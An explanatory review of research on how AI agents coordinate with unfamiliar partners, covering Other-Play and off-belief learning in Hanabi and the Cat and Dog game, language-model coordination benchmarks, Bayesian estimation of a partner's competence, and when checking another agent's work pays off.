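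In Hanabi, where the five colours are symmetric, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agent to also predict which of its cards were playable raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the best result. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

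Other-Play rules out only conventions that depend on telling symmetric options apart. One of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this convention because it treats them all alike. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the rule can also leave several equally good but incompatible strategies, and add a procedure for breaking such ties.

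The method also assumes that the designer knows the symmetries and that the partner follows the same rule. The second assumption matters in the lever game because an agent that chooses the 0.9-point lever gets no points if its partner chooses a 1-point lever.

### A safe action in Cat and Dog

Some actions work with a much wider range of partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small game to show this, which Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models under the name Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to name the animal, but he can see only a light that Alice may switch on. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall.

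| Alice's move | Bob's move | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
| Removes the wall (−5) | Names the animal he sees (+10) | 5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

"Light on" could equally well mean cat or dog. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *p* and then guesses, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. Removing the wall is always worth 5, so signalling is better only if *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to hold either convention, *p* is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0 on average.

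Bob's threshold is lower because, once Alice has signalled, he can no longer get the 5 points and would get only 0.5 for declining. He should guess if *p* exceeds 0.525. It can therefore be sensible for Bob to guess even when Alice should not have signalled.

The same calculation works for other payoffs. If a convention yields *a* when the partner shares it and *b* when the partner doesn't, and a safe action yields *s*, the convention is worth using only when *p* > (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). An agent therefore has to be more confident that its partner shares the convention when a misunderstanding would be worse.

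### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning finds the safe action by changing what an agent infers from its partner's moves. During training, the agent assumes that all past moves were random but that everyone will play well from now on. In Cat and Dog this works as follows:

1. Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so he learns nothing from it. A guess is worth 0 on average, and he declines for 0.5.
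2. Alice compares her moves, given this Bob. The light is worth 0.5, ending the game 1, and removing the wall 5, because Bob will name the animal that he can see.
3. Alice removes the wall.

Alice must treat past and future moves differently. If she expected random moves in future too, she would expect Bob to answer at random even with the animal in front of him, so she would end the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues saw this behaviour in agents trained to respond to a random partner. In ten training runs with each method, off-belief agents scored 5 with every partner, while self-play agents scored 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest.

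A grounded strategy uses only information guaranteed by the rules. If a Hanabi player says that a card is green, the card is green, whoever is speaking. The hint may also mean "play this card", but only to someone who shares that convention.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given starting assumption about past moves and a fixed degree of randomness in choosing actions. Developers who never speak to each other should therefore end up with matching agents, without needing a list of symmetries. They can also repeat the process. A level-2 agent assumes that past moves came from a level-1 agent, so if its partner passes up an apparently good move, it infers that the partner knows something. Each further level adds one more step of inference, which is the same for every developer.

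The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a network trained to imitate human players. The self-play agents had a different network design, so their row is only roughly comparable to the others.

| Training method | With a copy | With a separately trained agent | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
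| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Without any conventions, the level-1 agent scores about three points lower when it plays with a copy of itself, but its score drops almost no further when it plays with a separately trained agent. These results date from 2021, and Hayler and colleagues report that later methods score above 24 in cross-play.

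The proof assumes that players take turns. If they act at the same time, as in the game with ten identical levers, the method can settle on any lever, just as self-play does. Developers can avoid this by treating the moves as sequential, but the order can change the result, so they would have to agree on the order, as well as on the starting assumption and the number of levels.

A careless partner can still lower a careful agent's score. Suppose one agent always removes the wall as Alice and declines to guess as Bob, while the other always signals. They score 5 when the careful agent is Alice and 0.5 when it is Bob, so their average cross-play score is 2.75.

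### Language models in the same games

Other-Play and off-belief learning change how an agent learns a game. A language-model agent is usually given a new task as a written description, so Hayler and colleagues tested what such agents do without special training. Their main set has nine small games, each built around one difficulty, such as finding a safe option, breaking a tie or building up a convention over several rounds. They tested text agents, which read the current situation and choose one move at a time, and code agents, which write a program in advance that covers both roles. The researchers instructed the agents to coordinate well with independently built partners.

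Many of the models signalled in Cat and Dog anyway. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, switched on the light to signal a cat. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer this meaning, but adopted it as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light was naturally an active warning and so meant a dog.

The researchers also asked each text agent for its move 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so even a partner with the same habits could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. They removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob.

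The gap between self-play and cross-play was clearer with the code agents. Their programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles and −0.51 when programs from different models were paired. Removing the wall would have given them 5 points. Even programs written independently by the same model could do badly together. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.17 in self-play but −7.5 when two different ones were paired.

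Many of these programs relied on ordering. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Changing the wording also changed the text agents' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game early. An agent's safe choice in one version of a task is therefore weak evidence that it will choose safely in another.

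Copies of the same model can fail to coordinate, even though both should find the same convention natural. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself, but several models did worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that the partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think fell from over 95% to around 50% when the animal was a dog. A developer who runs many copies of one model should therefore write the convention into the copies' instructions rather than count on them to find it.

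Greater ability didn't reliably help. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than the far smaller Qwen3-14B, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning effort had mixed effects:

- GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to imagine a shared convention.
- Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort.
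- For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose only from 6% to 11%.

Hayler and colleagues point out that these failures have at least two possible causes, which their experiments can't separate. A model may reason poorly about what its partner will think, or it may not notice that no convention exists. The models also seemed reluctant to give up the 5 points. Most of the tests between different text agents used Cat and Dog, so the findings are better evidence about this kind of choice than about coordination in general.

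Labels in a game's text can also help strangers coordinate. Tiny Hanabi Fixed is a small card game with two equally good conventions worth 10 points and a safe option worth 8. Most code agents matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 points. An agent that ignored the labels would have had to take the safe option for 8 points.

But an obvious label can also favour a different choice from the payoffs. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and a different lever carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Both choices are easy to defend, but two agents that split this way would earn nothing.

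### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues try to reduce such clashes with a shared statement of principles called a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-written version, an agent should reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent can test for this by asking whether a different, equivalent convention could replace the signal, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped.

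With this definition in their instructions, text agents consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored 5 in all five of its games. Without the definition, the averages ranged from −1 to 7. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games left the range just as wide. However, Cat and Dog is a favourable case because the definition's first test describes the game's trap almost exactly.

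The hand-written definition lowered the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Each model played with copies of itself, so these counts don't show how well the definition works between different models. For code agents, the definition narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play only in Cat and Dog and the game with the arrow. The agents' programs changed in response to the definition but often failed to cover unusual situations.

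The researchers also had a model search for a better definition over 20 rounds, starting from five candidates. In each round, GPT-5.4 proposed a change to one of the best definitions so far, such as adding, removing or rewording a point. A critic, also a language model, then revised a set of independently written programs to fit the new definition, and the programs played each other. Only changes that improved cross-play in one randomly chosen game went on to the fuller test on both training games.

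The winning definition is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The search used only programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast, but the definition also helped when that model acted as a text agent, and it helped more than the hand-written version did. Gains were modest when programs from different models worked together, and models other than Grok showed no gains when their programs worked with others from the same model.

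A definition works best if every developer adopts it, but an agent can benefit from using it even if no one else does. Removing the wall works as long as Bob names an animal he can see, whatever his own instructions contain, but the 0.9 lever is useless unless the other agent chooses it too.

### The cost of avoiding every convention

Hayler and colleagues use the term over-coordination for reliance on a brittle convention that the partner may not share. The opposite failure is under-coordination, in which agents keep choosing the safe option when they could have built a useful convention.

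In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, removing the wall every time earns 50 points. Alice can instead signal in the first round while Bob declines to guess, which earns 0.5. Bob then learns the right answer, and so learns what the signal meant. The remaining nine rounds earn 10 points each, for a total of 90.5. If Bob learns this way, signalling earns more than removing the wall even in a two-round game, by 10.5 points to 10.

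Without a definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 as a text agent playing with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the hand-written definition, both scored exactly 50. This game is one of the six in which the definition lowered Grok's failure rate, here from 4% to zero, but Grok's average score fell by almost half, which a count of failures alone would not show.

The loss is probably smaller with strangers. In the same game, programs from different models averaged 25 points without the definition, half of what the safe option earns. Agents can also differ in how they learn a convention. In a variant where neither player knows which button produces which signal, Gemini 3 Pro planned one round of learning and Grok 4.1 Fast planned two, so their programs were incompatible.

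Off-belief learning has a related weakness. A level-1 agent treats every past move as random, so it ignores a convention even after its partner has followed it consistently for several rounds. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since people often adapt to each other within a single game.

People rely heavily on conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured this reliance in the card game Hanabi. Before each play, they calculated the probability that the card would fail, using only what the rules guarantee, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 off-belief agents, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people. Conventions probably explain most of the difference, although it also grows when partners simply tend to hint at playable cards.

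More conventions don't always mean better play. The level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52. But conventions do help the agents that use them. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked agents from playing cards in several situations where conventions mattered, all at once, scores fell by 1.84 points. Blocking each situation separately lowered scores by a total of only 0.77 points, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations.

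The human players came from an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. These conventions may be as arbitrary as those learned in self-play, but a stranger can look them up. An agent can sensibly use one when it has good evidence that its partner knows it.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, object to both avoiding conventions and simply following the partner's. In their example, a new chef in a kitchen can fit in with how the others divide the work, or suggest a better division if the others seem able to adopt it. The paper's agent learns to do this by training with partners that can follow different numbers of conventions. It tests what a new partner can do and steers towards the best option available to both. With partners that could follow several conventions, it did better than earlier methods.

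Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination the less harmful failure. This is reasonable when agents meet only once and a misunderstanding would be harmful, but less so in a long collaboration where early errors do little harm and both sides see the result.

The better choice also depends on how much an agent loses by being explicit. Players in Cat and Dog cannot talk, but most language-model agents can write to each other. For them, writing "row 1, column 2" instead of "(1,2)" is the equivalent of removing the wall, and it takes only a few more words. If removing the wall lost Alice 0.5 points instead of 5, she would need to be 97.5% sure of being understood for the light to be the better choice. Agents that can talk should therefore spell things out at first and abbreviate only once they have established a shared understanding of the task in dialogue.

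### When both agents give way

In some situations, no safe action works regardless of what the partner does. In Narrow Tunnel, another of the nine games, two agents start at opposite ends of a short passage and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one agent at a time, and they lose a point for each turn they take. One agent has to wait, but nothing in the game determines which one.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, each waits for the other. If they swap ends, both try to enter the middle tile and the rules block them. Programs from different models averaged −21.8 points, compared with −11.5 in self-play. Text agents playing with copies of themselves almost never failed, perhaps because they could respond to each other turn by turn.

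Driverless cars have run into the same problem. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually take the gap, but it fails when both cars do it. Miami New Times describes another video of two Waymo cars stopped at a Miami Beach intersection while traffic builds up. A blockage in San Francisco on 6 December 2025 is a less clear example, because two of the three cars appeared to have hit each other, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025).

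In each case the cars came from the same company, so a shared rule isn't enough if it gives both cars the same role. A general instruction to be careful can also give agents the same role. In Brittle Bridge, a bridge collapses if two agents stay on it together for too long, with a penalty of 1,000 points. With the hand-written definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge. The average score still improved from −150 to −16 because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

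Larger groups of copies face a similar difficulty. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of language-model agents guess numbers that should add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot the target, and then they lower their guesses together.

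Giving the agents different personas and telling them to think about what the others might do led to more stable and complementary roles, but didn't significantly change the overall success rate. Extra thinking could also stop an agent from acting, as when some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about how to respond to the group's result.

Agents can break a tie by choosing at random, without agreeing on who goes first. If two agents at the tunnel each toss a coin to decide whether to go or wait, exactly one goes in half of the attempts, so they need two attempts on average. GPT-5.2 used a random delay of this kind in its program for Brittle Bridge. Riedl found that groups succeeded more often at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random.

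This works only if a simultaneous attempt does no harm. The tunnel just blocks both agents, but two cars would have to move forward slowly enough to stop before they touch. A public priority rule is faster where one exists, and an owner who runs several copies can assign their roles in advance.

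## Estimating another agent's competence and deciding when to check its work

Safety margins, explicit messages and random tie-breaking all work without any knowledge of the partner, but they make the agent less efficient every time it uses them, even with a competent partner. If the agent meets the same partner repeatedly, it can estimate how competent the partner is and adjust its precautions.

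An agent can begin by asking its partners what they can do. In *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a robot joins an unfamiliar team that is tidying a house. It broadcasts its own abilities, and each teammate replies with facts such as its height, the heaviest object it can lift and how many steps its battery allows. A robot can measure these things about itself, but language models are much worse at predicting how often their own work will be right. An agent therefore has to judge a partner's accuracy from what the partner actually does.

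### Partner types and Bayes's rule

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork usually reduce the problem to a choice between a few partner types. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. It holds a list of types and a probability for each.
2. After each action by the partner, it updates the probabilities with Bayes's rule, P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action). Types that predicted the action well gain, and the others lose.
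3. It chooses the action with the best average result, weighting each type by its current probability. This is a best response to the mixture of types.

Suppose a partner is either skilled, succeeding at 90% of its jobs, or weak, succeeding at 50%, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. A skilled partner succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a weak one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. After three successes, the probability that the partner is skilled is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or 85%. If the partner fails its first job instead, the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

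A failure moves the estimate much further than a success. Each success multiplies the odds that the partner is skilled by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while each failure divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Three successes and one failure, in any order, leave the probability at 54%, barely above where it started. On very hard jobs, a success moves the estimate further than a failure. If skilled partners succeed half of the time and weak ones only 10% of the time, a single success multiplies the odds by 5.

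### PLASTIC and the partner that fits no type

*Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, builds this approach into an algorithm called PLASTIC. The agent knows the rules of its task and has already worked with other teammates. In the version called PLASTIC–Model, the agent records what each earlier teammate did in each situation and trains a model to predict that teammate's next action. Each model becomes a partner type, and a designer can add hand-written types.

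To choose a move, the agent simulates many continuations. At the start of each simulation it draws one type at random, according to the current probabilities, and keeps that type until the simulation ends. If it drew a new type at every step, the simulated teammate would switch between behaviours and reach situations that no single type would produce. The average over all the simulations approximates the best response to the mixture of types.

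Copying teammates who play badly limits how much a newcomer can help. PLASTIC instead looks for the most useful thing the newcomer can do, given that the others will carry on as they are.

Simulation takes too much computation in a game like robot soccer, where positions and movements vary continuously. For such games, Barrett and colleagues use PLASTIC–Policy, in which the agent learns a policy, or complete way of playing, with each past team and later chooses among these policies. It needs a separate policy for each team, whereas PLASTIC–Model can combine its models of individual teammates to represent teams it has never seen.

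The tests used more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated soccer. Independent developers wrote the teammates and didn't have to make them resemble earlier ones, but they were similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. This is encouraging for working with strangers in general, although all these teammates shared PLASTIC's goal.

Bayes's rule has an awkward property when the true partner isn't on the list. If a generally accurate model gives some action a probability of zero, and the partner takes that action once, the model's probability drops to zero and no later evidence can restore it. A poor model that predicts almost at random survives, because it never rules anything out. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a gentler update called polynomial weights:

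loss = 1 − P(action | type)

new weight ∝ (1 − *η* × loss) × old weight, with *η* no larger than 0.5

One surprise can now reduce a type's weight by at most half before rescaling. The table shows both updates for the two-type example.

| Partner's record | Probability of skill, Bayes's rule | Probability of skill, gentler update (*η* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs yet | 50% | 50% |
| One failure | 17% | 42% |
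| Three successes | 85% | 67% |
| Three successes and one failure | 54% | 60% |

The gentler update learns more slowly when the right type is on the list. Barrett and colleagues accept this because they expect their models to be imperfect, and informal tests supported the choice. The gentler update is less suitable for estimating a success rate. If a partner succeeds 60% of the time, Bayes's rule eventually settles on "weak", while the gentler update drifts slowly towards "skilled".

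Neither update can add a missing type. Suppose the partner succeeds 80% of the time, but the agent considers only a skilled type that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 50% of the time. Over a long record, an agent using Bayes's rule becomes almost certain that the partner is skilled, because the skilled type is far more likely to produce 80% successes. The agent then expects half as many failures as actually occur, and further evidence increases its confidence but not its accuracy. Barrett and colleagues measure knowledge of teammates on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is a uniform guess, and a confident wrong prediction scores below zero. They also note that a plan based on wrong models can be arbitrarily bad.

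A designer can reduce this problem by adding types in between, say at 60%, 70% and 80%. The agent should also compare its predicted failure rate with the observed one. A persistent gap suggests that the list of types is wrong, and the agent can then go back to its original safety margin.

### When a check is worth its cost

An estimate of a partner's competence is useful only if it affects a decision, most commonly whether to check the partner's work before relying on it. If the work is wrong with probability *p*, an undetected error causes a loss *L*, and a perfect check uses resources worth *c*, then checking is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*.

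After three successes, the partner in the example is skilled with probability 85% and weak with probability 15%, so the next job fails with probability 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 16%. If a failure means a loss of 20 units and a check uses 1 unit, the expected loss without a check is about 3.2 units, so the check is well worth doing.

With a loss of 20, no record could justify dropping the check, however long and clean. Even a partner who is certainly skilled fails 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 2. The result changes when less is at stake. With a loss of 8, the expected loss falls as the successes accumulate:

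| Successes in a row | Chance that the next job fails | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 16% | 1.27 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.96 |

The agent should now stop checking after the fifth success. The example also shows why the agent should consider every type its partner might be, weighted by probability. After three successes, "skilled" is clearly the most likely type, and an agent that assumed its partner was skilled would expect to lose 0.80 without a check, so it would skip the check. But the remaining 15% chance of a weak partner raises the expected loss to 1.27, which makes skipping the check a mistake.

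Real checks miss some failures, and a check that catches only a fraction *q* of them is worthwhile when *qpL* > *c*. In the case with a loss of 20, a check that caught just 30% would prevent an average loss of about 0.95, which is less than *c* = 1, so it would no longer be worthwhile. A second copy of the partner's model may have a low *q*, since it is likely to miss the same errors.

Checking another agent's work also provides evidence for deciding whether to check it again. An agent that stops checking, and has no other way to find out how the work turned out, can't update its estimate of the other agent's competence. It can avoid this by continuing to check a small random sample, even when no single check would be worth the effort on its own.

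### Judging a driver within seconds

Drivers have far less time to form an estimate. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply the same kind of inference to a driver's social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. They express it as an angle *φ*:

driver's utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other driver's reward

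At 0° a driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° about both drivers' equally, and at 90° only about the other driver's. At −45° the driver tries to get more reward than the other. The rewards reflect factors such as delay, comfort and distance between cars, and the researchers learned them from recordings of traffic on an American highway.

For each possible angle, the method calculates the path a driver with that angle would take, and it gives more weight to angles whose paths are close to the driver's actual path. Here the angle is the partner type. The starting probabilities could come from psychologists' earlier measurements, which classed about half of people as prosocial and 40% as individualistic.

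Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges. Compared with a baseline that treated the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes, modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the prediction error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. In a simulated left turn, an automated car let two selfish drivers pass, correctly predicted that a third would slow down, and turned in front of that driver.

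This angle describes what drivers want, not how well they drive. The method assumes that everyone acts to maximise their utility, so a driver who leaves no gap because he is looking at his phone will appear selfish. This mistake does little harm at first, since the automated car shouldn't merge in either case. It would matter more if the car then expected the driver to respond to a signal as an attentive but selfish person would.

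A more basic objection is that most encounters on the road are too short to learn much from. In the example with two types, the probability that a partner is skilled passes 95% only after six successes in a row, and a merge offers one or two comparable observations. Results from Schwarting and colleagues partly support this objection. In a simulation where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars had little effect on each other. It converged quickly once the merging car neared the end of its lane, then drifted away afterwards.

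So useful evidence does arrive, but only when the decision is near, and it may not stay accurate for long. In one of the recorded merges, the driver being merged in front of looked selfish after two seconds, cooperative by the fifth second as their car dropped back, and selfish again once the merge was over. Such an estimate is more useful for the current manoeuvre than as a lasting judgement about the driver.

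A car can get evidence about another driver sooner by probing, which means making a small move to see how that driver reacts. It might signal early and move to the edge of its own lane, then watch whether the driver behind slows down. The probe has to be safe even if the other driver does nothing, so the car needs its full safety margin before it tries. No reaction is ambiguous, because the driver may be unwilling to make room or may not have noticed.

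Language-model agents can test an unfamiliar agent at lower risk by giving it a small job to which they already know the answer, because a wrong answer then does almost no harm.

### Whether language models can identify a reliable peer

An agent that consults several others often has a written record of their earlier answers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether language models can use such a record. The model receives five past questions with four peers' answers, then must answer a new question given the peers' new answers. In the harder version, one peer is always right and the other three argue confidently for wrong answers.

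Zhou and colleagues split the work into two steps. The model first receives only the record and identifies the most trustworthy peer. It then receives that conclusion, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. This keeps a persuasive new answer from influencing the model's assessment of the record.

When the researchers trained small models on everything at once, the models mostly ignored their peers' past performance. One model answered 86.5% of a set of maths problems correctly. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles, so that the reliable peer was now wrong and the unreliable one right, its score fell only to 81.1%. A model that relied on the peers' past performance would have done far worse.

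With the two steps, models named the right peer 82% to 100% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the right peer 85% to 92.5% of the time. Two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, even after training for this task.

The small models probably struggle because the record doesn't show which answers were correct. A model has to mark the old answers itself, and if it can't answer hard science questions, it can't easily tell which agents answered them correctly. A weak agent may therefore fail to recognise a strong one in the subjects where it most needs help. Outside feedback, such as test results or a customer's complaint, would remove this obstacle.

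The peers in this version were also unusually easy to tell apart, with five right answers against none. If one peer were instead right 90% of the time and the other three 50%, all independently, the best peer would have the highest score outright after five questions in only about 72% of cases. In the other cases, even perfect marking would show a tie for first place or a weaker peer ahead.

An agent that trusts a peer because of its track record can be misled when that peer is wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.5% in the normal setting, but 35% when the historically reliable peer gave a wrong answer and a historically unreliable one gave the right answer. GPT-5-mini fell much less, from 85% to 75%, which suggests that it checked the answers more against its own knowledge. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but Gemini's drop is far too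 large for that.

In another test, all four peers were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% when it ignored the record and 35% when it used the record. Adding the model's own independent answer raised the lower score to 55%. An agent should therefore work out its own answer before it reads the answer of a peer it trusts.

### Noticing evidence and acting well on it

An agent can judge its partners correctly and still use that judgement poorly, as happens in teams that identify an expert but don't follow it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) separates the ability to judge partners from the ability to act on that judgement. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check, help the partner or take over. The instructions state how the partners behave and what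 everything costs, so the researchers can calculate which choice has the lowest expected total cost, including its effect on later decisions.

The table shows how often each model made all three decisions correctly and its first choices in two groups of scenarios where information was at stake.

| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Best first choice where learning pays off later (of 15) |
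|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Unreadable answers ended a scenario and counted as errors, which lowered the scores of Qwen and DeepSeek in particular.

Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories to separate noticing a change from acting on it correctly. The histories in each pair differ only in the evidence or in the rules behind it. The best decision is the same for both histories in five pairs and differs in the rest. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their decision in all 36 pairs, but they made the best decision for both histories in only 35, 31 and 34 pairs respectively.

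In one pair of cases, the models choose a contract after a partner's first job is inspected. If the job passes, keeping the ordinary contract is cheapest. If it fails, a more expensive contract that rewards performance is better. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more careful after a failure, but they paid for too much protection both times. Checking only whether their choices responded to the evidence would not have revealed this.

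The needless tests come from scenarios in which a model can test one of two contributors before the work begins. In 32 of these, the best choice is not to test. The seven models together bought 108 needless tests, and 61 of those would have been useless even if free, because the result could not improve a later decision. In another case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven bought it.

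The example of the skilled and weak partners shows how information can be worthless. With a loss of 20, the agent should check the work whichever type the partner is, so a trial job to find out the type would not change its decision. With a loss of 8, the same trial could have some value, because the agent doesn't need to check a skilled partner's work.

Some models also skipped useful tests. Of the 42 scenarios where a test was worth its cost, Haiku skipped it in eight and Qwen in five. A general instruction to check more, or to check less, can't correct a model that buys needless tests in some situations and skips useful ones in others.

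An agent can also learn about others' competence from ordinary work, if it divides the work in the right way. In one scenario, an agent can either reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 against 1.860. But the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked, whereas relying on one adviser lets it learn whether that adviser was right. Over all three rounds, the average cost is 8.68 when relying on one adviser and 9.28 when reserving both routes.

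Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes. Yet when the same kind of information was sold as a separate audit, Sonnet bought it in all seven scenarios where it was worthwhile. In the seven matching scenarios where it could have learned from the work itself, Sonnet never made the better choice. It seems much better at verifying as a separate action than at learning from delegation.

Several models also misdirected their help. In one assembly task, the model can support either of two contributions at the same cost. Support raises the first contribution's success rate from 69% to about 85%, and the second's from 55% to 77.5%. Sonnet supported the second, where the gain is larger, but later work depends more on the first, and supporting that one brings the expected total cost to 12.4 instead of 14.3.

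Better estimates alone didn't fix these problems. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partners' hidden states, calculated from the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its decisions but changed three others from right to wrong, while Haiku corrected six and made five worse. A developer may do better to calculate the loss from each option in ordinary code and use the model only to supply the inputs.

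These scenarios are short, and each model played each one once. The models were also given their partners' probability of failure, which a real agent has to estimate. The mistakes are therefore fairly strong evidence of a weakness in decision-making, but GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score is weaker evidence that it would judge an unfamiliar partner well.

### Competence that varies, changes or stays hidden

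So far the partner's competence has been one fixed number. Real partners are often good at some things and bad at others, so a single number can send an agent to the wrong one. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, propose a memory that records reliability by kind of task. For each peer, the score on a new task is in effect a weighted sum over past tasks:

score ∝ Σ (result × similarity² × *γ*<sup>age</sup>)

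The result is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Similarity measures how closely the old task resembles the new one, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives older results less weight.

The researchers tried this with three small models as peers, on six benchmarks outside the areas the system had trained on. Always using the best single peer gave 57.5% correct answers, and a majority vote gave 59.1%. Choosing the peer with the highest score, before seeing any answers, gave 60.7%. Knowing in advance which peer was best on each benchmark would have given 60.8%. The gains are small because these peers left little room for improvement. They also depend on someone marking the answers afterwards, and accuracy fell when the memory received fewer marks.

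The memory also records which peers tend to be right and wrong together, because agreement between peers that make the same mistakes is weak evidence that they are right. Including this information improved the choice of peer in most tests, by up to about three percentage points.

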